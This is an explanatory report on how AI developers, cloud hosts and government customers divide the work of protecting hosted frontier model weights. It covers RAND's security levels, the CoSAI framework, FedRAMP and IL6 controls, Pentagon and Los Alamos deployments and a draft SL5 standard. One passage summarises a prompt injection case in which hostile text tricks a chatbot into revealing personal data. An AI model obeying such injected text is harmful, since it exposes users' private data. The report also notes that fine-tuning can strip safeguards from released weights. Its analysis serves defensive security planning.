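# Dividing security duties among AI developer, cloud host and government customer for hosted frontier model weights

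## Model weights, hosting and the idea of shared responsibility

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the software converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights determine nearly everything the model can do, so anyone with a usable copy can run the model and alter it. Companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly keep the weights to themselves and sell access.

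Government agencies often cannot buy access in that form, because some of their data is not allowed to leave their own networks. The weights have to be installed where the data is instead, on machines in a government cloud, a classified network or a government laboratory. *Hosted weights* are a developer's weights on machines that a cloud company or a government operates. Three organisations help protect them. The *developer* trained the model and owns the weights. The *host*, usually a cloud company, operates the machines. The *government customer* uses the model and authorises the system it runs on. There is no settled view on who should hold the encryption keys, guard the servers, install patches, read the logs and pay if the weights leak.

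### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, singled out the weights because they combine the results of every expensive step of training in one thing that can be stolen. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only machines to run the model and its architecture, meaning the layout of the calculations, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The estimated cost of running the model is below half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). These figures are old, but running a stolen model still costs far less than training one.

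Weights are easier to guard than most of what a developer knows. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the techniques and know-how behind a model are found in source code, documents and people's heads, and some can be passed to a rival in a brief conversation. Because weights are a file, an organisation can restrict access to them, count the copies and record who opens them, so it makes sense to assign duties for protecting them.

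Models whose weights companies publish on purpose, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews at length, show most clearly what happens after a theft. Download sites can remove such a model, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can go on using and sharing it, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. Users can also strip out the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the behaviour the developer tried to prevent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible. The same applies to a stolen copy. The developer cannot reset it like a leaked password and can only train a different model.

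The loss from a stolen model shrinks somewhat over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lead of the best closed models over the best freely downloadable ones at less than a year, so a stolen model may not stay far ahead of what is freely available.

The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second; its references are to a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The two findings are compatible if theft by an intruder is distinguished from a leak. The lack of documented thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

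### A vendor's secret in somebody else's system

In an ordinary cloud contract, the customer rents machines and stores its own secrets on them. With hosted weights, the most valuable secret may belong to the AI developer, while the customer and the host control the systems that store it.

A developer may rent accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, from a cloud company. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how the developer then keeps control of the software but gives up physical control of the servers and the links between the chips, which exposes the weights to operators it cannot audit. The weights also stay unchanged in the chips' memory for long periods while the model answers perhaps millions of requests, so an attacker with access to the hardware can collect fragments at different times and piece them together.

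Alternatively, the cloud company runs the model itself and sells it as a service, as Amazon's cloud division, AWS, does with Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter. This keeps customers' questions away from the developer, which a government customer will want, but it also prevents the developer from checking on its own weights.

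Each party stands to lose different things if the weights are stolen. The developer could lose its investment, its commercial lead and any say over how people use the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a rival state that steals weights could wipe out potentially years of national technological advantage. The government customer shares in that national loss. As a user, it also has to protect its own data and a service it has come to depend on, and an opponent could study a copy of the same model for weaknesses. The host doesn't own the weights or carry out the government's work, so its losses would come mostly through contracts, security accreditations and the trust of its other customers. Those losses depend a good deal on what it has agreed to. A thief who removes the safeguards and passes the model around can also harm people who have no contract with any of the three.

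The recurring example in this report is a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), which a cloud company runs for a defence agency on a network classified Secret, the US level below Top Secret. The example assumes one byte per parameter, so the file is 10¹² bytes, or about one terabyte; at two bytes per parameter it would be two terabytes. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, but moving it over a network takes about two and a quarter hours at one gigabit per second and just over nine days at ten megabits per second. For this reason, RAND counted the size of frontier models as a help to the defence. Its stricter recommendations include a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system, but its experts disagreed strongly about that measure. Some thought it very effective with almost no side effects, while others thought it useless and damaging to legitimate work.

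### How cloud companies divide security work

Cloud companies already split security tasks with their customers under the shared responsibility model. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company protects the hardware, software, networking and facilities that run its services, and the customer's share depends on which service it buys.

Customers have the most responsibility when they rent bare infrastructure. On Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual computers, the customer looks after the operating system and its security updates, any software the customer installs, and the firewall settings. The provider takes on more on a managed platform. AWS's *Shared responsibility* gives the example of the storage service S3, where Amazon also runs the operating system and the platform, and customers are responsible for "managing their data (including encryption options)", classifying it and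 setting permissions. With finished software, such as a subscription chatbot, the provider runs the whole technical stack, and the customer mainly decides who may use the software and what they may put into it.

US defence officials also use the shared responsibility model. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported on a conference in Washington on 28 July 2026 at which Gordon Deng of the Air Force Research Laboratory said that an agency that keeps more control of its infrastructure must also keep the staff to run it. Dave Raley, who works on the Marine Corps' Operation Stormbreaker, listed patching, logging, network monitoring and incident response among the tasks that somebody must do under every arrangement. He said the open question for each task is whether the agency or the cloud provider does it.

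The shared responsibility model assumes that there are two parties and that the data in need of protection belong to the customer. Neither assumption holds for hosted weights. *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?*, from the AI cloud company CoreWeave, makes all client-side data "the sole responsibility of the Client" and makes CoreWeave responsible for the buildings, computers, storage and network. If the developer is the client, the weights are correctly treated as the client's data, but the government agency is only an "end user" with no security duties in CoreWeave's table, even if it owns the building. If the agency is the client, it is solely responsible for a file that it does not own and perhaps cannot open.

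A responsibility model designed for AI can still leave out the cloud host. Google's *Risks*, part of the company's security framework for AI, assigns each risk to a "Model Creator", a "Model Consumer" or both, and a company that only operates the machines is neither.

Some duties already involve the developer, host and customer together. AWS says that some developers on Bedrock require Amazon to have people review content as a condition of access to their models. The developer sets this duty, and the host carries it out on material the customer supplied. A table with only "provider" and "customer" columns does not show this division well.

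### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The most direct attempt to extend the shared responsibility model to AI is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's governing board approved the framework, which is non-binding guidance, on 26 May 2026, and the reviewers included staff of Amazon, Anthropic and Google. CoSAI's announcement, *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), says the framework is needed because after a failure the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the tenant, and the application team blames the limits of the AI model.

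CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers:

- business and usage, where an organisation sets its policies and meets the rules of its sector;
- information, which covers the data that go in and come out;
- application, the software around the model;
- platform, the machines and services that run the model;
- model provider, the training and supply of the model itself.

It then describes eight roles, which it calls personas, and lets one organisation fill several. Its overarching principle is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". Several parties may carry out or support a task, but one of them answers for the result.

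CoSAI illustrates the method with a prompt injection attack, in which hostile text tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider is responsible for how susceptible the model is to such tricks, the cloud provider for keeping the damage from spreading between tenants, the application developer for the filters and access controls that should have stopped the attack, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach. This improves on a two-column table because it treats the cloud provider and the model provider as separate parties.

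The framework offers much less on weights, which it never mentions. "Model Theft" appears once, in a sample prompt for asking an AI assistant who owns that risk. Readers have to infer who is responsible for weights from neighbouring entries. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for "Model Safety & Security Systems" and the cloud provider accountable for "AI Compute Infrastructure", with each supporting the other. Suppose that one of the host's technicians copies the terabyte in the example from a storage server. The host is accountable if this is a failure of infrastructure, but the developer is accountable if encryption of the weights is one of the model's security systems.

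CoSAI could fairly reply that these are two activities, each with one accountable party. CoSAI does tell organisations in its framework to divide a system until each part has one accountable party, and to ask which layer's controls failed. But the published tables do not cover the parts that matter for weights, such as custody of the file and its keys. The role closest to custody is "AI Model Serving". Whoever fills it should check that a model is intact when it loads, and run it in an isolated environment or under confidential computing, which uses hardware features to hide data in use from the machine's operator. The host fills that role on Bedrock, the developer fills it on rented accelerators, and the agency could fill it on a government's own servers.

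The summary table is also less clear than the principle. For rented infrastructure, CoSAI marks all five layers as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although the table's legend reserves "customer-owned" for cases where the customer has full accountability. CoSAI leaves consequences and liability to law and contracts.

### Grades of security

FedRAMP is the US government-wide programme for approving cloud services, and FedRAMP High is its strictest standard authorisation for services that hold unclassified government data. The Defense Department grades clouds by impact level. Impact Level 6 (IL6), which the system in the example would need, covers data classified up to Secret. Both gradings are based on the sensitivity of the government's data, not the sensitivity of the vendor's weights.

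A system is *air-gapped* if it has no network connection to outside systems. An air gap removes the easiest routes for a thief, but not all of them. RAND lists 38 ways to attack weights, including digital access to air-gapped networks, bribery, and hardware compromised before delivery.

RAND's own scale starts from the attacker. It has five security levels, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

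| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of weights where practicable; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Few central copies; interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing; compliance with FedRAMP High |
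| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated storage network; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

FedRAMP High is one of many items listed at SL4, so that authorisation alone does not bring a cloud to SL4. RAND does not place a Secret network on the scale. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels, where opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop anyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published a first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

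RAND wrote its recommendations for AI companies protecting their own weights. One of the five settings it considered, though, was on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model. The developer can still limit what its software allows there, but the site's operator handles guards, searches for unauthorised devices and supervised access to the machines.

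## Where frontier models run for governments, 2024 to 2026

The organization that runs the machines does much of the security work by default, because it controls the site's guards, servers and networks. A contract can assign duties to another party, but few government AI contracts are public. In most deployments, therefore, the identity of the operator is the best available clue to who protects the weights.

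### Services for unclassified work

In the simplest arrangement, the government never receives the weights. In August 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, its FedRAMP-authorised chatbot service for organisations (Kelley, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, 2026). The agency sends questions to the service and gets answers back. As with other finished software, the provider does nearly all the security work.

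According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, the US nuclear weapons laboratory passed over an ordinary corporate licence and set up its own instance of ChatGPT in its own part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so that staff could ask sensitive unclassified questions. Sandia has the service to itself, but Microsoft presumably still holds the model weights because it owns Azure's machines.

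The Pentagon's version, GenAI.mil, is much larger. The Defense Department announced the web portal in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data and is one level below the IL6 of the Secret-network example.

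The Pentagon also uses some of the same developers' models on its classified networks. These are separate from the unclassified networks, so a model that serves both will in practice need a copy of its weights on each. Every additional network therefore adds a copy, which makes it harder to follow RAND's advice to keep few central copies.

### Cloud regions cut off from the internet

In May 2024 Microsoft deployed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies to use on top-secret information. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, said no major language model had previously run fully separated from the internet (Manson, 2024). He described a special network "only accessible by the U.S. government" and worried that a model might learn from the agencies' questions and then reveal something (Quartz, 2024).

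OpenAI trained the underlying model, Microsoft ran it and the agencies used it, so this was an early case of the three-way division. Chappell's description rules out OpenAI supervising the weights over the internet, but not visits by OpenAI employees with security clearances. Microsoft's staff could probably reach the machines, as a cloud company's staff normally can.

Anthropic's Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and for a time the only one, according to a New York Times report that the Miami Herald carried in May 2026. The military did some of its work with Claude through software from Palantir, a data-analysis company that also supplies the Maven Smart System for military operations. Palantir is a fourth organisation in the arrangement, alongside the developer, cloud host and government customer. A company in that position passes users' requests to the model,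 so it may hold logs and login credentials that matter for security even if it never holds the weights.

The arrangement broke down in early 2026. Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company is contesting in court, and began moving its classified work to other models. On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved. The Palantir work had moved months earlier, and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

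Michael's figure measures work, not whether the model's files have been deleted. Switching an application to a different model leaves the old model's weights on the servers. Someone still has to find and delete every copy of Anthropic's weights, on networks that Anthropic may be unable to inspect, and then convince Anthropic that the job is complete.

### The Pentagon's agreements with several developers

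Michael also told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon had begun to sign up several suppliers a year earlier, in July 2025, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the companies were to build prototypes, which became the basis of the tools now on the department's classified networks.

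Agreements for the classified networks themselves followed between February and May 2026. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk* dates xAI's to 23 February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his company's agreement late on 27 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). On 1 May the department named seven companies and, within hours, an eighth, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026): Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The department plans to use their technology at IL6 and at Impact Level 7, the grade above it, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office.

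The companies on that list are in very different businesses. OpenAI trains models, Oracle rents out computing, Nvidia is best known for its chips, and Google does all three. Working out who protects a given set of weights requires knowing whose model runs on whose machines, which the list does not show. The pairings can be awkward. When OpenAI signed, its models were not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, although the two companies had just announced a partnership, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* (2026). If Google runs Gemini on its own machines, developer and host are the same company, which leaves only two parties to divide the security duties.

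OpenAI's deployment is the closest real match for the trillion-parameter example, since OpenAI agreed to supply its models only through cloud networks. Engadget reported that the company would also send engineers to work with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI describes keeping its own security-cleared employees involved. A developer can therefore have some presence on a network that its office computers cannot reach. How much those employees can do to protect the weights depends on what the host and the department let them see.

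Very little is public about how these agreements divide security duties. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a freedom of information lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. One contract covers OpenAI's classified deployment, and in September 2026 Biddle was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. All four of the 2025 agreements contain an "information sharing" provision, under which the company and the department share data with each other. Senator Warren's office complained in July 2026 that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails, but that complaint concerned misuse of the models and does not clarify who must guard the weights.

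### The Los Alamos transfer

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico runs an OpenAI model on Venado, a government supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes a plan to work with Microsoft to install o1 or another o-series reasoning model there, for researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories to share. Los Alamos announced in January 2025 that Venado would then move to a classified network.

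In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights of o3 to a government laboratory in locked metal briefcases, as Joshua Keating reported in April 2026 in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. This is the best public description of how a frontier model reaches a government site, and in it the developer keeps hold of the weights all the way to the laboratory. It is not clear whose guards they were, or whether OpenAI, Microsoft or the laboratory's own staff installed the model.

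At first scientists used the model for many kinds of research. Keating dates Venado's move to the classified network to August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), in an announcement of 28 August, says only that it happened "earlier this year". If Keating is right, the weights were on the machine for about three months before the move, and they were just as valuable then as afterwards. The laboratory moved Venado to use it for weapons research, and any extra protection for OpenAI's weights was a side effect.

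The model now runs on a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, and staff at the three laboratories reach it from their desktop computers. Los Alamos National Laboratory has since reported that use is growing. A private company, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy. "Government-run" is therefore a slight simplification, since the machine's day-to-day operators probably work for a contractor under the department's rules. The security of OpenAI's weights depends on both the contractor and the department. Neither Keating's article nor the laboratory's August announcement makes clear who holds the keys to the weights, or whether OpenAI may return to check on them.

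OpenAI will also have to care about what happens when Venado is retired. Vox puts the average lifespan of a supercomputer at three to five years, so Los Alamos would retire Venado, which dates from 2024, between 2027 and 2029. Somebody will then need to account for every drive that has held the weights. Los Alamos planned two more machines for the summer of 2026, Mission and Vision, both designed for AI. One is for weapons research and the other is for less classified science, which partly makes up for the projects the laboratory cut off when it moved Venado. If both machines run OpenAI's models, there will be more copies of the weights to track.

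### New hosts for classified work

Two announcements in the summer of 2026 gave developers more places to put their weights. On 30 June Amazon launched a Secret cloud for the classified work of private companies, as Konkel reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). It also offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. The customer for the Secret cloud is a company, perhaps a defence contractor, rather than the agency whose secrets are at stake. If such a contractor runs a frontier model there, the developer may have no direct agreement with the government about that copy.

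CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the largest developers, announced a different plan on 30 July with Leidos, a defence contractor. CoreWeave will install its platform for intelligence agencies and the Pentagon inside sensitive compartmented information facilities, the sealed rooms where the US government allows people to store and discuss classified intelligence. Leidos will handle accreditation, the secure architecture, cyber operations and the connection to the agencies' work, according to Constantin (2026), *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*.

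This plan splits the host's job between CoreWeave and Leidos. CoreWeave's ordinary terms make it responsible for the building, but an accredited facility may belong to someone else. If "cyber operations" includes monitoring for intruders, as it usually does, Leidos will monitor a platform that CoreWeave supplies. A developer that puts its weights there would want to know in advance which company must notify it if the weights leak.

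The table compares these arrangements. "Probably" marks an inference from the way cloud companies usually divide their duties.

| Arrangement | Host | Who has physical access | Does the developer have any connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise, unclassified, 2026 | OpenAI and its suppliers | Probably OpenAI's suppliers | Yes; OpenAI provides the service |
| ChatGPT instance at Sandia, unclassified | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Unknown |
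| Gemini on GenAI.mil, unclassified, from 2025 | Google | Probably Google | Yes; Google is developer and host |
| GPT-4-based model for intelligence agencies, Top Secret, 2024 | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | None over the internet; visits by staff unknown |
| OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks, 2026 | A cloud company; which one is unknown | Unknown | Cleared OpenAI staff take part; remote connection unknown |
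| o3 on Venado at Los Alamos, classified, 2025 | The laboratory, which Triad manages | Laboratory staff; others unknown | None over the internet; visits by staff unknown |
| Amazon's Secret cloud for industry, 2026 | Amazon | Probably Amazon | Depends on whose model a customer runs |
| CoreWeave and Leidos in secure facilities, planned 2026 | CoreWeave, with Leidos for security | Unknown | Unknown |

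## The case for making the cloud host the main custodian

A cloud company that runs a Secret region already has buildings approved for classified work, staff with security clearances, people monitoring the network, and test results for all of its security measures. A developer or agency that wanted to protect the weights to the same standard would have to duplicate most of this, and neither is likely to do it better than a company whose business is running data centres. This is the argument for having the developer hand over the weights, the agency check the host's evidence, and the host be accountable for the weights' security.

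AWS lists its Secret Region as approved at IL6, and a newcomer cannot quickly match that. The Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's IT agency, sets the rules for cloud companies. According to its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), a company cannot get IL6 approval until it has a contract that lets the government clear its buildings. A developer with no classified contract therefore cannot build a Secret cloud first and look for customers afterwards.

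CoSAI's framework provides some support for making the cloud host the main custodian. It makes the platform provider responsible for maintaining certifications such as FedRAMP, and it does not list guarding copies of the weights on other companies' machines among the model provider's duties.

### How one system inherits another's controls

*Control inheritance* means relying on a security control that another party already operates and has had assessed. For US government systems, the controls come from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control is a short instruction, and many have blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, the dual authorisation control requires two people to approve certain commands, and the organisation specifies which ones.

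A baseline is a selection from this catalogue. FedRAMP High is one baseline, and IL6 builds on it. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an early online catalogue of controls for RAND's top security level, lists three additions:

- CNSSI 1253, the rules for choosing controls for national security systems;
- an overlay, or set of changes, for classified information;
- FedRAMP+, the Pentagon's own extra controls.

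If two of these sets disagree, the later one on the list takes precedence.

IL6 also requires the host to use dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified processing, according to the DISA rule reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024). Users connect through the Pentagon's Secret network or another approved circuit.

An accredited outside firm then tests the host's controls and writes a report. For a commercial IL6 cloud outside government premises, DISA validates the report jointly with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which clears contractors' facilities. DISA's authorising official, who can accept risk on the department's behalf, signs a provisional authorisation. It covers only one of the host's cloud services.

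The agency that wants to use the service has its own authorising official, who reads the evidence, considers the risks of the agency's particular use, and signs an authority to operate. A customer responsibility matrix shows, control by control, how the two approvals fit together. The host operates the inherited controls, and the agency relies on the evidence for them. Shared controls require work from both, and customer-owned controls are the agency's alone. DISA warns that the split varies even between hosts selling the same type of service, so the agency has to check it for each host. The agency also inherits any weaknesses that remain in the host's system.

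The developer signs neither approval unless it is selling a cloud service itself. If it runs its model on a host's rented machines and sells access to the Pentagon, DISA treats both companies as cloud providers. The developer inherits the host's controls, but it needs its own provisional authorisation and, as the prime contractor, is "ultimately responsible for complete compliance". Inheriting controls saves the developer from repeating the host's work, but accountability moves to the host only if the host sells the service.

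### Four controls for the trillion-parameter model

If the host sells the trillion-parameter model to the defence agency as a finished service, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), which covers the customer's side, makes the host responsible for everything from the physical network up to the application.

Physical access is the easiest control to inherit. The host manages the doors, guards and server racks, and the agency relies on the assessment of those protections. They also cover the developer's weights, with no work by the developer, because the weights are in the same building as the agency's data.

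Audit logging is shared. The host records what happens on its machines and in the service, while the agency manages its users' accounts. A cybersecurity provider working for the Pentagon monitors the connection between them. DISA expects all three to investigate incidents together, because any of them might notice an attack first. The developer is not included, although it may know best what an attempt to copy a model looks like.

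The host is responsible for flaw remediation, or fixing known defects, in all the software in the service. The exception is a defect in the model itself, because the host cannot retrain someone else's model.

The case for the host is weakest on key management. DISA requires that the agency be able to encrypt stored "DOD data" with keys that only the agency controls, and one stated reason is to limit what the cloud company's employees could reach. The Pentagon is therefore unwilling to make the host sole custodian of Pentagon data. The weights belong to the developer and are not obviously "DOD data", so the rule does not settle who should hold the keys to them.

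The answers change if the agency rents bare infrastructure and installs the model itself, or keeps the whole system on its own premises.

| Control | Finished service | Rented infrastructure | Agency's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Host | Host | Agency |
| Audit logging | Host and agency | Host for the underlying machines; agency for what it installs | Agency |
| Flaw remediation | Host | Host for the underlying machines; agency for operating systems and applications | Agency |
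| Keys for the agency's data | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| Keys for the weights | Left to the contract | Left to the contract | Left to the contract |

DISA's guidance on managed platforms is inconsistent. One passage makes the host responsible for the platform's operating system, and a later one makes the agency responsible for "guest operating systems". DISA sensibly tells the two parties to write the division of duties into their service agreement, so readers can't tell from the guide alone who patches a server that holds weights.

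The host has much less to offer on government premises. An existing approval for its commercial cloud can inform the assessment of an on-premises copy of that cloud, but doesn't replace it. Assessors have to repeat part of the work because the hardware and location are new, and the system inherits some of its controls from the government site rather than the host. The host may still supply the technology and the operators, but the government provides the building and the guards.

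### What the approval papers tell the customer

A customer that inherits security controls from its cloud host relies on documents about work it does not see. In August 2025, ProPublica described a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Information Systems Agency in February for Azure Government, its cloud for unclassified government work. Engineers based in China helped maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems, supervised by US "digital escorts" with security clearances. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed this arrangement in the plan.

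The 125-page plan describes "escorted access" for staff who have not passed screening, about two-thirds of the way through. It does not mention that some of those staff were foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, the assessment firm it was paying, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos strongly denies that companies can buy a favourable result from it.

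John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called the episode a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". An AI developer is in a worse position because it may have no right to read the plan. The department told ProPublica that it treats the information in such plans as proprietary, so a developer could leave its weights with an approved host and never learn who maintains the servers.

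The Pentagon changed the rules later in 2025, ProPublica reported. Cloud companies may no longer use staff from adversarial countries on Pentagon systems, escorts must understand the technology they supervise, and logs must identify the escort and the person escorted. Microsoft had already stopped using engineers in China for this work. The new rules close the gap that reporters found, but they depend on the same process of written disclosure and paid assessment.

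A cloud service can also win approval despite serious doubts about its security. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes another ProPublica investigation, into Government Community Cloud High, a Microsoft suite for sensitive government information. FedRAMP's reviewers could not vouch for the suite's security, yet the programme authorised it with a kind of "buyer beware" notice for agencies. Agencies that read the notice could weigh the risk, but a developer that checked only whether the service was authorised would have missed the warning.

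FedRAMP has been rewriting its process since early 2025 under the name FedRAMP 20x. It published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 25 June, and they become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). A "FedRAMP authorization" is now called a "FedRAMP Certification", and Classes A to D replace the Low, Moderate and High labels. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the name changed because too many people wrongly believed that an authorisation accepted the risk on behalf of the whole government.

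Some of the changes should make inherited controls easier to judge. Instead of a security plan, hosts will supply a record of the security decisions they have made and a list of the weaknesses they have decided to accept. They must also send quarterly reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A record of decisions is better evidence than a plan, although a host could still describe its staffing as vaguely as Microsoft did.

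Other changes leave more for the customer to check. FedRAMP used to set many of the values the catalogue leaves open, but now expects hosts to choose most of them and compete on quality. Two hosts with the same class of certification may therefore protect their systems quite differently. According to Schellman, an assessment firm, FedRAMP certifies services directly under 20x, without requiring an agency sponsor. That lets more hosts into the market, but customers can no longer count on a sponsoring agency having examined the service first.

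The effect on IL6 is not yet clear. FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under Rev5, its older process, on 11 June 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. The 20x version of High, Class D, is further behind than the other classes. FedScoop reported that FedRAMP planned to pilot it between October 2026 and March 2027. DISA's January 2025 guide builds IL6 on the FedRAMP High baseline, so the Pentagon will presumably have to decide how Class D fits. Hosts will have less freedom at IL6 in any case, because DISA requires them to use values set by the Pentagon or in CNSSI 1253, or tailored by an authorising official.

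### Whose secrets the baselines protect

The main objection to relying on these controls is that impact levels depend on the sensitivity of the government's data, and the agency chooses the level with its own mission in mind. A host could pass an IL6 assessment without anyone asking what the weights are worth or which employees can copy them.

The host can reasonably answer that guards and locked racks protect whatever is in the building. This argument is convincing for physical access and mostly convincing for network monitoring and patching, but less so for controls that someone has to tailor to what they protect. Two-person approval, for example, protects the weights only if someone has included copying them in the list of commands that need approval. A host that wrote its list with the agency's data in mind could easily leave out the command that moves a model from one server to another.

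Treating the weights as extremely valuable would not solve this problem, because it would leave the IL6 baseline much as it is. That baseline is already set for high confidentiality and high integrity, the top ratings on the government's scale. Those ratings measure how much harm a loss would do, whereas RAND's levels measure how capable an attacker the system can stop.

The agency could fill the gap by contract. DISA lets agencies add controls, including any from the NIST catalogue, to their agreements with hosts, so an agency could explicitly require the host to protect the weights. It would be spending negotiating effort on the developer's property, but it has some reason to, since it also loses if a rival state gets the model. The developer has a stronger motive but is not a party to the agreement.

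### What the draft SL5 standard adds

The SL5 draft of March 2026 fills in many of these blanks for model weights. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53, so a host that already follows the catalogue could adopt it without changing frameworks. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and state support.

The draft, version 0.1, covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. The complete standard is meant to build on IL6, but the draft leaves the detailed mapping between the two to later revisions. The exact gap between an IL6 host and SL5 is therefore not yet documented, but several of the draft's requirements plainly go further than IL6.

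The biggest change is the *weight enclave*, an isolated part of an air-gapped network that contains only the machines that need direct access to the weights. Only software that the organisation has tested and signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Each enclave must be within one physical facility, and a hardware limit on outgoing data means that any large transfer has to use encrypted physical media. IL6 separates the host's Secret cloud from its other clouds, and an enclave would also separate the weights from the rest of the Secret cloud, including the many administrators who don't need access to them.

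Two people would have to authorise any operation on the weights or their keys, at least one of them from a small group of specially vetted custodians. Two authorised people would also have to be present whenever anyone was in the protected area. A technician with a legitimate login and a plausible reason still could not copy the terabyte weights file alone.

The requirements for accelerator chips are the most demanding. The weights would arrive encrypted, and only the chip would decrypt them. The chip would control which parts of its memory the surrounding server could read, and the server could not override this. It would also encrypt traffic to other chips, run only signed code, resist physical tampering and provide attestation, which is signed evidence of the software it was running. Someone with full control of the server should then be unable to read the weights.

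With chips like these, the host would still guard the machines and keep them running, but its staff could not read the weights. A host might welcome this, because employees who cannot read the weights are much less likely to leak them. But someone other than the host could then control the keys, which removes one of the main reasons for trusting the host with everything.

The draft is also stricter about buildings. It draws on the standards for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence and calls for shielded racks that weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

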